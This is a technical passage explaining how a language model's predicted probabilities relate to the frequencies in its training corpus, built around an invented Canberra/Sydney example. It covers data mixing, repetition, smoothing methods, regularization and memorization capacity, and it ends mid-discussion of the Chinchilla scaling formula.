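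Changing the mixture may barely affect a model's results on some tests. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier Ai2 corpus, compares models with a billion parameters trained on several mixtures. Taking every source in full gives 83.5 percent web pages, 13.8 percent code, 2.5 percent reference material and 0.2 percent books. Other mixtures left out code or contained a large share of reference material. All the models predicted web pages about equally well, but those trained without code were worse at predicting code. A low average loss on web text is therefore weak evidence of which weights the developers used.

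#### From token shares to votes

A mixing table gives token shares, and the weighted count needs occurrences of the context. To get from one to the other, one needs the rate at which each source uses the context. Let m(s) be the share of training tokens from source s, r(s) the number of times per token that the context occurs there, and rₖ(s) the number of times per token that continuation k follows it. Then

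qₖ = Σ m(s) rₖ(s) / Σ m(s) r(s),

with the sums now running over sources. In the invented corpus, reference entries hold 15 percent of the tokens and mention the capital once every 100 tokens. The forum holds 75 percent and mentions it once every 1,000, and the blog holds 10 percent and mentions it once every 400. Multiplying these out gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 again. If the developer decided to take a third of the tokens from each source, Canberra would get 0.74, Sydney 0.07 and Melbourne 0.19.

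A source with a small share of the tokens can still supply most of the occurrences of a context if it uses that context often enough. In the Olmo 3 mix, Common Crawl supplies about 1,800 times as many tokens as Wikipedia and Wikibooks. If Wikipedia and Wikibooks used some context 100 times as often per token as Common Crawl does, they would still supply only about 5 percent of its occurrences. For an obscure subject that web pages almost never mention, their rate could be thousands of times higher, and they would then supply most of the occurrences. Published mixing tables list the shares m(s) but not the rates r(s), which differ for every context, so a reader cannot calculate from a table how much any source contributes to a particular answer. The wording of a prompt can also favour some sources, as a later section explains.

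*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* gives German 7.2 percent of the first and largest phase of training and 15.3 percent of the second, while the recipe its developers started from gives 5 percent to all languages other than English. The larger share means more German sentences about the capital of Australia, but it does not change any count after the English words "The capital of Australia is", because a German sentence is a different context. If the extra German shifts a real model's answers in English, it does so because the two languages share parameters, which the count formula leaves out.

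### Repeated passes

Reading the whole corpus twice doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the formula, so the frequencies stay the same. Repetition changes them only when some documents are repeated more than others.

Training runs commonly used to repeat every document the same number of times. *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples* (Charton and Kempe, 2024) reports that OpenAI's first GPT model was trained on each example 100 times on average, and GPT-2 on each one 20 times. Later models are trained on most of the corpus once and on a few specialised sources two or three times.

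In the first training phase of Soofi S, the number of passes over a source ranges from 0 for large pools of medium-quality web pages to 8.4 for a small set of high-scoring German web pages. High-quality and synthetic web pages get between 2 and 6. These repetitions turn 16.35 trillion tokens of source text into a planned 23.05 trillion tokens of training text. *Placement Is Free, Composition Is Not* (2026) describes a corpus of 42.1 billion tokens, from which training drew 144.2 billion, an average of 3.4 passes. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports up to 16 passes over some sources of openly licensed text in its longest run. Its developers call this excessive and expect that a mixture designed for a run of that length would do better.

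Developers often repeat data to keep proportions constant as the total grows. For the last stage of training its previous models, Ai2 prepared mixtures of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that the developers used the mathematics data twice in the 100-billion mixture and four times in the 300-billion one, because steady proportions had worked better in their experiments. The share of mathematics stays roughly the same, but each statement in it counts for more relative to a statement from a source large enough to supply fresh text.

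For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues also varied how often individual web pages were repeated. A classifier, a small program trained to sort text, gave each page a quality score. Its examples of good text were mostly instructions with answers, chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, while its examples of poor text came from general web pages. In one illustration of the method, the researchers discard the lowest-scoring 40 percent of pages and repeat the top 5 percent seven times. They worked out a separate curve relating quality score to repetition for each of 24 topics, with a maximum of seven repetitions.

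This can undo the effect of removing duplicates in the invented corpus. Suppose the developer merges the six entries into one, and the classifier then puts that entry in the top 5 percent and the other two documents in the range that is used once. The counts become 7, 3 and 1, and the probabilities 0.64, 0.27 and 0.09, close to the original 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Canberra's lead came from six separate documents before, but now it comes from a classifier that scores text written like a reference entry highly. Someone who looked only at the final model could not tell which of the two had produced the lead.

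Charton and Kempe give a reason why developers might repeat some text more than the rest even when they have no view about its quality. They trained small models on mathematical problems, repeating a random subset of the examples and using the rest once. Models that saw 600 million different examples once never learned modular multiplication. Models that saw the same total number of examples, with 25 million repeated 18 times each and 150 million used once, reached 92 percent accuracy. Because these problems were computer-generated, the result may not carry over to ordinary text. Random selection leaves the expected frequencies the same, but any one selection favours some documents by chance. For example, if the thread happened to be used twice, Sydney would be as frequent as Canberra.

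#### Plans, consumption and order

Training does not always apply the planned weights. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives percentages for a designed mixture and notes that the first stage used only the first 6.4 trillion tokens of a schedule of about 8 trillion. Training of the larger Olmo 3 model stopped after 5.5 of the 5.93 trillion tokens in its mix. If the text is well shuffled, stopping early leaves the proportions about the same, although a rare statement may fall in the part left out of training. Sampling adds another small error. To avoid it, the developers of the Turkish model in *MoganBert-TR* (2026) fixed the order of the text in a file before training, and every source ended up within 0.13 percentage points of its target.

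The order of the text matters more. The weighted count gives a token the same weight whether it appears on the first day of training or the last, but Soofi S trained in phases with different mixtures. English web text fell from 50.3 percent of the first phase to 36.4 percent of the second, while German, code and instruction data all rose. During most of the second phase, the developers shrank the training steps from their peak size to a hundredth of it. They put their best text there because they expected the model to retain it most effectively as the steps shrank.

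At each stage, training moves the model towards the frequencies of the current mixture. Suppose a first phase uses all eight invented documents and a second phase leaves out the forum thread. If the second phase ran until its loss reached the minimum, the thread would have no effect, and Sydney's probability would fall towards zero. A shorter second phase would leave Sydney's probability between zero and 0.3. No single set of document weights gives the exact result of training in phases, and adding up the tokens over all phases gives the last phase too little weight.

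### Text written by other models

Developers also add text that other language models have written, usually by rewriting documents that people wrote. After its main training stage, Olmo 3 had a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens, about 57 percent of which came from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label as synthetic.

One of these sources consists of questions and answers that an Alibaba model generated about Wikipedia passages. It supplies 3.0 billion tokens, more than the 2.51 billion from Wikipedia and Wikibooks in the whole main stage. Another source, with 5.9 billion tokens, contains multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini generated from Reddit posts and comments. The developers made both sources to improve scores on particular kinds of question, which also gave the underlying articles and threads extra weight.

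The multiplication can be much larger. The Soofi S corpus includes the German part of SYNTH, a dataset generated from 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles. The full dataset has 79.6 million texts, or about 1,360 per article.

If a model rewrote one of the invented reference entries ten times and each version kept the sentence about Canberra, the counts would be 16, 3 and 1, and Canberra's probability would rise from 0.60 to 0.80. But a rewrite may not keep the sentence. A quiz version might ask "Which city is the capital of Australia?" and answer "Canberra". This would raise the count for "Canberra" after the question but not after "The capital of Australia is", because the two are separate contexts in the count formula.

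A rewriting model can also change the answer. If it turned the forum thread into a quiz, it might keep Sydney or correct the mistake to Canberra. With the correction, the weighted count would include a statement that no forum user made, and that statement's frequency would depend on the rewriting model's probabilities.

### Tokenizers and the weight of single tokens

Because developers set mixing proportions in tokens, the tokenizer can affect how much text each source contributes. Suppose a developer gives two languages a billion tokens each, and the tokenizer needs 1.3 tokens per word for one and 2.6 for the other. The second language gets half as many words and, if people write about the same things in both, half as many statements about the capital of Australia. If the developer instead uses all the available text in both languages, the second language has more loss terms per word but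 keeps all its statements.

Splitting a word into more tokens does not change the probability the model gives it at the minimum loss. If "Canberra" were two tokens and the other cities one each, every mention of Canberra would add two terms to the loss. The first token would still follow the context six times out of ten, so its probability would be 0.6. The second would always follow the first, so its probability would go to 1 and it would add nothing to the minimum loss. By the chain rule, the whole word would still get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

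Differences between tokenizers also make published proportions less exact. The developers of Soofi S took the token counts for their first two phases from the descriptions of the individual datasets, whose makers had used different tokenizers. They warn that the shares are approximate. They used their own tokenizer to count the tokens consumed in training.

The best mixture may depend on the tokenizer. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) compares ways of choosing source weights for the Pile, a corpus built from 22 smaller datasets. The developers of one method, DoReMi, had published weights calculated with a 256,000-token vocabulary. These weights worked less well than expected with a 50,000-token vocabulary, and the developers supplied a recalculated set. They suspected that the tokenizer was responsible but could not explain why.

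A developer can also give each token its own weight in the loss, or skip some tokens by giving them a weight of zero. The probability of a continuation then becomes the total weight of its occurrences after the context, divided by the total weight of all continuations of that context.

A weight that depends only on the context cancels out, so it doesn't change the frequencies that minimize the loss. For example, doubling the weight of every token that follows "The capital of Australia is" leaves the three cities at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The doubling only makes errors on that context count more, which helps the model match that context if it lacks the capacity to match everything. Training on instruction data often counts only the answer, not the user's question. The model then learns nothing directly about how questions continue, but the relative frequencies within answers stay the same.

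If a weight depends on the token that came next, the frequencies do change. Write uₖ for the weight of continuation k and pₖ for its unweighted frequency. The minimum is then at

qₖ = uₖ pₖ / Σ uⱼ pⱼ.

If a developer filters out tokens that look like noise, and the single mention of Melbourne is among them, the remaining shares are two thirds for Canberra and one third for Sydney. A developer could instead give more weight to tokens that the model predicts poorly. Suppose each token's weight is one minus the probability the model currently gives it, and the program treats that weight as a fixed number at each step. Training then settles where the model's probability qₖ is proportional to pₖ(1 − qₖ), where pₖ is the corpus share. For the three cities, this gives about 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15. The model would understate the common answer and overstate the rare ones, even with unlimited capacity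 and training. A loss with such weights is no longer a strictly proper scoring rule for the corpus frequencies.

### What "the corpus" means

"The corpus" can mean the documents a crawler collected, the pool left after filtering, or the text the model read, with some documents missing and others repeated. The count formula applies to the last of these. Two datasets of Olmo 3's main stage share a name. Ai2 notes that its *Dolma 3 Pool* contains the text before repetition and mixing, and directs readers who want the training data to a separate dataset. Someone who counted statements in the pool and compared the shares with the model's probabilities would be testing the wrong prediction. A statement that occurred mainly in mathematics pages would be undercounted by a factor of eight relative to one that occurred in ordinary web pages.

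Outsiders can do the calculation properly for a few models. Ai2 has released a reconstruction of the text Olmo 3 was trained on. *Placement Is Free, Composition Is Not* gives the sources, sampling weights, tokenizer and random seed, and its developers say others can use these to rebuild the training text exactly. The same is nearly possible for Soofi S, but a licensed archive of German newspapers and trade magazines, about 1.3 percent of the first phase, is not open to the public. If a developer does not publish the text or its weights, outsiders cannot work out what frequencies the model should match.

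A survey organisation can check its weights against a census of the population it wants to describe, but Ettinger and colleagues weighted their documents to improve scores on a set of tests. Olmo 3's training mix is heavy in science and code, light in repeated text, and almost entirely in English. No group of people wrote in those proportions, so even if a model matched the mix exactly, its probabilities would not estimate how often any group says that Sydney is the capital.

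## Contexts that occur only once, and smoothing

The ten statements about the capital of Australia share a context only because we shortened it to five words. A real model also conditions on everything before those words. If no two of the eight documents have identical text up to a mention of the capital, each mention has its own context. The count formula then gives a probability of 1 to Canberra in six of these contexts, to Sydney in three and to Melbourne in one. None of the contexts has the shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent.

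### How fast contexts become unique

Short contexts recur often, but adding a few words can make them rare. "The United", an example from *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (2024), occurs many times in any large corpus, followed by different words. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports 851,000 matches for "I was a panda" but only five for "I believe I was a panda", of which just two were independent of each other.

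Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, measured how often token sequences in new text are missing from a full training corpus. They checked Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile was complete against the Pile's 334 billion tokens. Five percent of the two-token sequences did not occur in the Pile, compared with 98 percent of the ten-token sequences and 100 percent of the 100-token sequences. The longest sequence ending at a given point that also occurred in the Pile averaged 4.74 tokens.

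Merrill and colleagues assume that at least nine in ten tokens carry at least 1.8 bits of uncertainty, so each extra token roughly triples the number of sequences a person might write. That number reaches the size of the Pile at around 23 tokens, so longer sequences should almost never recur there by chance.

Many long sequences recur in real corpora because people copy text. Merrill and colleagues sampled documents from the Pile's test set and found that a quarter of them shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text. For runs of 100 tokens the figure was 13.6 percent, and 2.4 percent of the samples appeared in the training text in full, all 1,000 tokens. But a copied passage usually continues as the original did, so copies raise the count of a long context but add little variety to what follows it.

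### What an exact match would be

*The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues, 2024) defines the empirical distribution of a corpus of M documents as a probability of 1/M for each whole document. A model that used full contexts and reached the minimum loss would have exactly this distribution. If it were trained on the eight invented documents, each sample would be an exact copy of one of them, chosen at random.

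Such a model has a tiny loss. By the chain rule, its total loss on each document is ln 8 ≈ 2.08 nats, because the only uncertainty is which document the text comes from. This averages about 0.004 nats per token over the 4,000 tokens. On any text outside the corpus, its loss is infinite. It also gives no prediction for the bare prompt "The capital of Australia is" unless some document opens with those words.

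So matching frequencies is informative only when a model pools the counts of contexts it treats as alike. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, and an n-gram model pools all contexts that end in the same n − 1 tokens. This can discard relevant context. In an example from *Deep Learning for Physicists*, the text so far is "London is the biggest city in", and a model that uses only the last two words has just "city in" to predict from.

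The probability of Canberra depends on how we group the contexts. If we pool the ten statements by their last five words, Canberra gets 0.6. If we also separate reference entries from forum threads, it gets 1 in the entries and 0 in the thread. If we pool by the last word alone, Canberra shares the probability with every other word that follows "is" in the corpus. All three results match the corpus frequencies, and we can't tell from the counts which one to prefer.

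One can, however, test a grouping on new text. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers held out a tenth of the tokens in TinyStories, a corpus of short, simple stories, from training. Longer contexts made the predictions much better but also widened the gap between training loss and held-out loss, because more of what the model had learned was particular to the training stories.

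The count-based model in *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) finds the longest ending of the current context that occurs anywhere in the corpus and predicts the next token from the frequencies of the tokens that follow it there. With a 360-billion-token version of the Pile, the median match was six tokens long. For more than half of all tokens, the matched context had only one continuation in the corpus, so the count formula gave it a probability of 1. That continuation was correct about 75 percent of the time.

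A single recorded continuation is therefore good evidence, but much weaker than the formula implies. Liu and colleagues also note that the model was good at finishing common phrases and words such as "hippopotamus", but poor at predicting facts, such as the first token of a name. "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is" is a prediction of the harder kind.

### Setting probability aside for the unseen

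N-gram researchers dealt with this problem by smoothing, which moves some probability from continuations that occurred to ones that did not. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) gives an example in which "party on" occurs 20 times, once in "party on Stan Chen's birthday" and never in "party on Tuesday". The count formula gives "Stan" a probability of 1/20, which is far too high, and "Tuesday" zero, which is too low. In the invented corpus, Melbourne similarly gets its 0.1 from one blog post, and Perth gets zero.

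The simplest remedy adds a small number λ to the count of every token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and λ = 1, Canberra's probability after our five words falls from 6/10 to 7/50,010, or 0.00014. Even with λ = 0.0001 it falls to 0.40, because the additions total 5 across the vocabulary, compared with ten real observations. Adding λ never worked well for n-gram models.

Good–Turing smoothing first estimates the total probability of unseen continuations as n₁/N, where n₁ is the number of items that occurred exactly once and N is the total number of observations. Here only Melbourne occurred once, so the estimate is 1/10.

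We can see why this is reasonable by removing each statement in turn and checking whether its city occurs among the other nine. It does for the six Canberra and three Sydney statements, but not for the Melbourne one. Since one statement in ten names a city that the others don't, we should expect the next statement to name a new city about one time in ten. If we take the reserve from the three cities in proportion to their frequencies, they keep 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09.

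The estimate depends on what counts as one observation. The three mentions of Sydney come from one thread, so if we count documents, Canberra has six, Sydney one and Melbourne one, and the reserve becomes 2/8, or 25 percent. Repetition by one writer makes the corpus look more complete than it is. For a context that occurs only once, n₁/N is 1/1, so the same formula reserves all the probability for unseen continuations. That context alone would then give no information about what comes next, whereas the count formula would give its one continuation a probability of 1. Liu and colleagues' 75 percent lies between the two.

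Good–Turing also adjusts the count of each item that did occur. An item seen r times counts as if it had occurred

r* = (r + 1) nᵣ₊₁ / nᵣ

times, where nᵣ is the number of items seen exactly r times. With three cities this breaks down. No city occurred twice, so Melbourne's adjusted count is 2 × 0/1 = 0. The method needs counts pooled over a whole corpus. If a million sequences occurred once and 300,000 occurred twice, a sequence seen once would count as 0.6 occurrences. Even then there are gaps at high counts, and Malagutti and colleagues describe a later fix that fills them in by fitting a line.

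Absolute discounting is simpler, because it subtracts the same amount D from every count that is not zero. With D = 0.5, the three cities get

(6 − 0.5)/10 = 0.55, (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25 and (1 − 0.5)/10 = 0.05.

The discounted probabilities add up to 0.85, which leaves 0.15 to share out. Canberra loses a twelfth of its probability and Melbourne loses half, so the method reduces the least reliable counts by the largest proportion. The amount set aside also grows with the number of different continuations, since each one's count falls by D. For a context with ten different continuations in ten occurrences, the method would set aside half the probability.

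*Scalable Text Mining with Sparse Generative Models* (2016) gives a common rule of thumb, D = n₁/(n₁ + 2n₂). For the million sequences seen once (n₁) and 300,000 seen twice (n₂), D would be 0.625. Goodman instead picks the D that best predicts text kept out of training.

### Sharing out the reserve

Smoothing methods usually distribute the reserved probability according to a model with a shorter context. After "The capital of Australia is", a method could use the frequencies after "capital of Australia is", then "Australia is", then "is", and finally the frequencies of single words. Katz smoothing uses the shorter context only for continuations with no count in the longer one. Interpolated methods mix in the shorter context's estimate for every word, and Goodman reports that they usually work better, because a count of one or two gives a poor estimate by itself.

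A problem arises with words like "Francisco". It is common in American news text, so a method that goes by single-word frequency gives it a substantial probability after "on", even if "on Francisco" has never occurred. But "Francisco" occurs almost only after "San". "Tuesday" follows many different words and is far more likely to turn up after a new one. Kneser–Ney smoothing, which uses absolute discounting for the first step, therefore shares out the reserve by the number of different contexts a word follows:

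(number of different words that precede w) / (the same number, added up over all words).

To apply this to the invented corpus, we need counts for the rest of its text. Suppose "Perth" occurs four times, each after a different word, and "Springs" occurs nine times, always after "Alice". For the table, we assume that these two words and the three cities are the whole vocabulary, and we go straight from the five-word context to single words.

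| Word | Share after discounting | Occurrences in the corpus | Different words it follows | Result, reserve shared by occurrences | Result, Kneser–Ney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.55 | 7 | 2 | 0.585 | 0.57 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | 7 | 5 | 0.285 | 0.30 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 3 | 3 | 0.065 | 0.08 |
| Perth | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Springs | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.01 |

Sharing the reserved probability in proportion to how often each word occurs gives "Springs" more than twice as much as "Perth", while Kneser–Ney gives "Perth" four times as much as "Springs".

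The Kneser–Ney probabilities have a loss of 0.951 nats on the ten statements, compared with 0.898 for the plain frequencies. But they give a new statement that names Perth a loss of 3.2 nats, while the plain frequencies give it an infinite loss.

Kneser–Ney divides the reserved probability among words according to how many distinct contexts each one follows, not how often it occurs. "Canberra" follows "is" six times, but that counts as one context, so five of the six occurrences don't affect its share. Linguists call the number of distinct contexts a type count, as opposed to a count of occurrences, or tokens in the older sense of the word.

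In models with longer contexts, using type counts can overturn a majority. Kneser–Ney uses ordinary counts only at its longest context and type counts at every shorter one. Suppose the model looks back further than five words, and a prompt ends in "The capital of Australia is" after words that never precede the statement in the corpus. The model then falls back on type counts for the five-word context. If all six entries open with the statement, the start of a document is the only thing that precedes it there. If the statements in the thread come after three different words, the type counts are 1 for Canberra, 3 for Sydney and 1 for Melbourne, which gives Sydney 60 percent before discounting. Merging the six entries into one gave the same result, but here every document is still in the corpus.

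Goodman reports that interpolated Kneser–Ney, or a close variant of it, predicted new text better than every other smoothing method in a large comparison he had published with Stanley Chen. Because the method ignores most repetitions, this result suggests that how often a corpus repeats something is not always the best guide to what people will write next.

### How a neural network smooths

A neural network gives some probability to continuations that never occurred, even though it has no table of counts and no formula for reserving probability for them. One cause is that contexts share parameters. N-gram researchers tried to get the same benefit by sorting words into groups. Goodman explains that if a corpus contains "party on Monday" and "party on Wednesday", a model that groups the days of the week can infer "party on Tuesday". A network learns its own groupings by representing words and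 contexts as vectors (lists of numbers), and similar vectors lead to similar predictions.

*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) traces how training corrections spread between tokens in the GPT-2 models, using the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." The models' vectors have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so the correction for one token also affects others as it passes back through the output layer. When the correct token is "1907", much of the rest of the correction goes to nearby years. When it is "May", some goes to other months. This is a sensible form of smoothing, since someone else could well have been born on that date in 1908.

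The spillover is also crude. The signal for "May" reinforces "Might" and "Must", which are related to a different word with the same spelling, and the signal for "1907" reaches unrelated fragments such as "metry". According to the study, the mixing takes little account of the context and dilutes precise feedback.

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, studied how a model represents contexts after very long training. In their analysis, two contexts with the same set of observed continuations get vectors that point in the same direction, even if the frequencies of those continuations differ. "The capital of Australia is" and "My favourite Australian city is" would get such vectors if Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne were the only words that followed either. The model can still keep separate frequencies for each context, in a component of the scores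 that does not interfere with this alignment.

They tested this on a four-layer network and a cut-down version of TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 3,050 contexts, only about 400 of them distinct. Training brought the loss to within roughly 0.0001 of its minimum. So a network can match corpus frequencies almost exactly, at least when the corpus is tiny, its contexts recur, and training goes on long enough. In doing so it loses its smoothing, because the gap in score between observed and unobserved tokens grows without limit.

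#### Early stopping and weight decay

At any finite point in training, the gap is also finite, so the unseen tokens keep some probability. For example, take a context that occurs once, followed by Canberra, and a model that starts with a probability of one third on each of the three cities. Suppose each training step adds the full push from the section on cross-entropy to each city's score, which is one minus the predicted probability for Canberra and the negative of the predicted probability for each of the other two. Canberra's probability then rises from 0.33 to 0.58 after one step, 0.72 after two, 0.80 after three and 0.93 after ten. The count formula gives 1, which the model approaches ever more slowly.

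Developers use this deliberately in early stopping. They keep some text out of training, check the model's loss on it as training proceeds, and keep the version that predicts it best. Malagutti and colleagues trained their models this way. Further training would keep lowering the loss on the corpus, but by fitting details that do not recur in new text.

Weight decay has a similar effect. It shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, which acts much like a penalty on large parameters in the loss. For a simple version, put the penalty on the scores themselves, as λ/2 times the sum of their squares. If a context occurs N times, the loss is then lowest where

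pₖ − qₖ = (λ/N) zₖ,

with pₖ for the corpus frequency of token k, qₖ for its probability in the model and zₖ for its score. High-scoring tokens end up below their corpus frequency and low-scoring ones above it, and the difference shrinks as the context becomes more common.

With λ = 0.1 and three cities, a context that occurred once, followed by Canberra, gives Canberra a probability of 0.84. If it occurred ten times, always followed by Canberra, the probability is 0.97. The ten statements that split 6, 3 and 1 give about 0.59, 0.30 and 0.11. The penalty works roughly like discounting, in that the probabilities stay closer to the observed frequencies after ten observations than after one, but it doesn't require counting. In a real network the penalty applies to the parameters rather than the scores, so its effect on any one context is harder to predict.

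Zhao and colleagues connect the two mechanisms by following the best solution as the penalty shrinks towards zero, which they use as a stand-in for ever longer training. By the same analogy, stopping training early resembles keeping a penalty in place.

Developers can also add smoothing explicitly. Label smoothing, common in machine translation, adds a term to the training loss that pulls every prediction towards equal probabilities for all tokens. Malagutti and colleagues prove that for an n-gram model this amounts to adding λ to the counts. Label smoothing with a strength of 0.1 would lower the probability of Canberra from 0.60 to about 0.55 and spread most of the difference over the rest of the vocabulary.

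They also show that any classical smoothing method can become an extra term in the loss of a neural network, because minimising that loss is the same as training on smoothed frequencies. On WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, all five methods they tried improved predictions of new text. The best method, which mixes in the frequencies of shorter contexts in fixed proportions, lowered perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) from 147 to 137, a drop in cross-entropy of about 0.07 nats per token. Kneser–Ney reached 142, no better than several simpler methods. The corpus was small and the smoothed counts covered only pairs of tokens, so the ranking may not hold for large models.

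#### How much the networks smooth

Sampling text from a network gives an estimate of how much probability it assigns to unseen sequences. Merrill and colleagues sampled 500 documents from the largest of the Pythia models, a family trained on the Pile, and compared them with the newer human text. They found that 8 percent of the model's two-token sequences did not occur in the Pile, compared with 5 percent of those in the human text. For ten-token sequences, the figures were 93 percent for the model and 98 percent for the human text. By this measure, the model gives slightly too much probability to unseen pairs and slightly too little to unseen longer sequences.

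McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, had found the reverse in models trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia. In the models' text, 2 to 3 percent of word pairs were new, against 6 percent in human text, but sequences longer than six words were new more often than in human text. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the difference in scale may explain the opposite results. The sampling rule probably matters as well. McCoy and colleagues drew only from the 40 most probable words at each step, which excludes the rare continuations that would produce most new pairs. Merrill and colleagues drew from the full distribution, so their result better reflects the models' probabilities.

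A third comparison suggests that networks often smooth away useful detail. When Liu and colleagues mixed their count-based probabilities with those of several neural models, perplexity on new text fell, by 73 percent in the best case. Mixing helped even the largest model they tried, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Among the tokens that Llama 2 rated very unlikely, the corpus's only recorded continuation was right about half the time. But the counts came from the Pile, not Llama 2's own corpus, so the model may never have trained on some of these passages.

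### One pass or several

Training on the whole corpus twice leaves every frequency unchanged, as explained in the discussion of document weights, but it changes what the model learns from contexts that occur only once.

During a first pass, the model predicts each token before training on it. If the corpus is a random sample from the source distribution, the gradient at each step is, on average, the gradient of the loss on that distribution. Training on fresh text therefore lowers the loss on what people write in general, without reaching the minimum for the particular documents in the corpus. In the calculation above, the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.58 after reading the context once, so it has learned something from the document but is far from reproducing it word for word.

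On a second pass, the model has already moved towards the token it is about to predict. Following the gradient now reduces the loss on this corpus, which pushes the probability of the observed next token towards 1 in each unique context. The probability of "Canberra" rises to 0.72, and to 0.93 by the tenth pass. The training loss also stops being a fair estimate of the loss on new text, because the model has already seen the answers.

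Training can change how the network groups the contexts of the ten statements. If it treats them all alike on the first pass, each statement adjusts the same three scores, and the probabilities move towards 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Further passes train the network to distinguish the entries from the thread, because that lowers the loss on both. The model would then give Canberra a probability close to 1 in a passage that reads like an entry, and Sydney a probability close to 1 in one that reads like the thread. The corpus frequencies would match the model's average prediction over the documents, but not its prediction in any one of them.

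The Pythia models come in two sets, one trained on the Pile and the other on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Vera Zúñiga (2026) points out in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* that this copy has only about 207 billion tokens, while both sets of models trained on about 300 billion. The second set therefore went through its corpus about 1.45 times. It trained on every document at least once and on nearly half of them twice, which restored some of the repetition that the cleaning had removed.

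Vera Zúñiga compared two Pythia models of the same size, one from each set. He started each from random pairs of tokens, always took the most probable next token, and recorded how often the output ended in a single token repeating forever. The original model did this in 46 percent of cases and the one trained on the cleaned copy in 43 percent. He does not conclude that repetition is harmless, because the two corpora differ less than their names suggest. He also cites an earlier finding that repeated data is most harmful within a particular range of repetition, which the Pile may not reach.

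The original Pythia models are no cleaner an example of a single pass, because the Pile contained many copies of the same text. They were trained on 300 billion tokens, about nine tenths of the Pile by Merrill and colleagues' count of 334 billion, so training was designed not to repeat any document. But a single pass over the corpus still repeats any copied passage.

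## What a model of limited capacity can match

A real network computes every prediction from one fixed set of parameters, whereas the proofs assume a table with a separate entry for each context. The corpus contains far more contexts than those parameters can store, so even contexts that recur thousands of times compete for capacity.

### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training models on text that contains no patterns. They drew every token at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits of information and a 64-token sequence carried 704. No sequence helps to predict another, so a model can only get its loss below 11 bits per token by memorizing. The researchers added up the reductions below 11 bits over all the tokens in the training set, and repeated the experiment with larger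 sets. Each model's total rose with the size of the set, then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences.

Morris and colleagues divided the maximum by the number of parameters and got about 3.6 bits per parameter. In their main table, the average is 3.51 bits with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the storage added very little. They call these figures lower bounds because training may not find the most compact way to store the data.

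Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, from models trained on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data method with another family of small transformers (the standard design for language models) and found between 0.78 and 0.83 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the set-up, and nobody has measured it this way on a model with billions of parameters.

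To compare these figures with a corpus, we need the corpus's size in bits. A model doesn't have to store what it can predict from general patterns, such as the second half of a common word. It would have to store the remainder, which the loss measures when read as a message length. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports the loss of 77 public models on web text collected in August 2026. One of them, a 9.7-billion-parameter model from the Delphi family, had a loss of 0.446 nats per byte. Its tokens averaged 4.9 bytes on that text, so this is about 2.2 nats, or 3.2 bits, per token.

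Morris and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3 model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The corpora of Motif 3 and Soofi S are of similar size. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold about 29 billion bits. At 3.2 bits per token, its corpus contains about 48 trillion bits, roughly 1,700 times as much. If the model holds only 0.8 bits per parameter, the corpus contains 7,500 times as much as it can hold. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model would need more than 13 trillion parameters to reproduce the whole corpus, even if it used none of them for general patterns.

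A model of this size therefore cannot come close to reproducing every document exactly, as the minimum loss on full contexts would require. Morris and colleagues confirmed this on a small scale by training models on 64-token passages of web text and testing whether a model given the first 32 tokens would complete the passage. Models trained on very small sets completed every passage. As the sets grew, the completion rate fell until it was almost the same as for passages the model had never seen, so the remaining successes came from predictable text. The result doesn't apply to passages that a corpus repeats many times, because they had removed all duplicates from the training sets.

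Storing frequencies takes much less capacity than storing documents. In the invented corpus, a model that gives each city a third after "The capital of Australia is" has a loss 0.201 nats, or 0.29 bits, higher per statement than a model that gives the exact shares. Over ten statements, the difference is 2.9 bits, less than the estimated capacity of one parameter. If the same statements occurred ten million times in a large corpus, the exact shares would reduce the total loss by 2.9 million bits, and the model would still have to store them only once. Frequent contexts contribute more to the gradient, so training tends to use capacity on them first, though it doesn't explicitly compare the capacity used with the reduction in loss.

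### The distance from the source distribution

Researchers have measured how the loss on new text falls as models and corpora grow. The usual summary is a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 in a study known as Chinchilla. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) writes it,

L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β).

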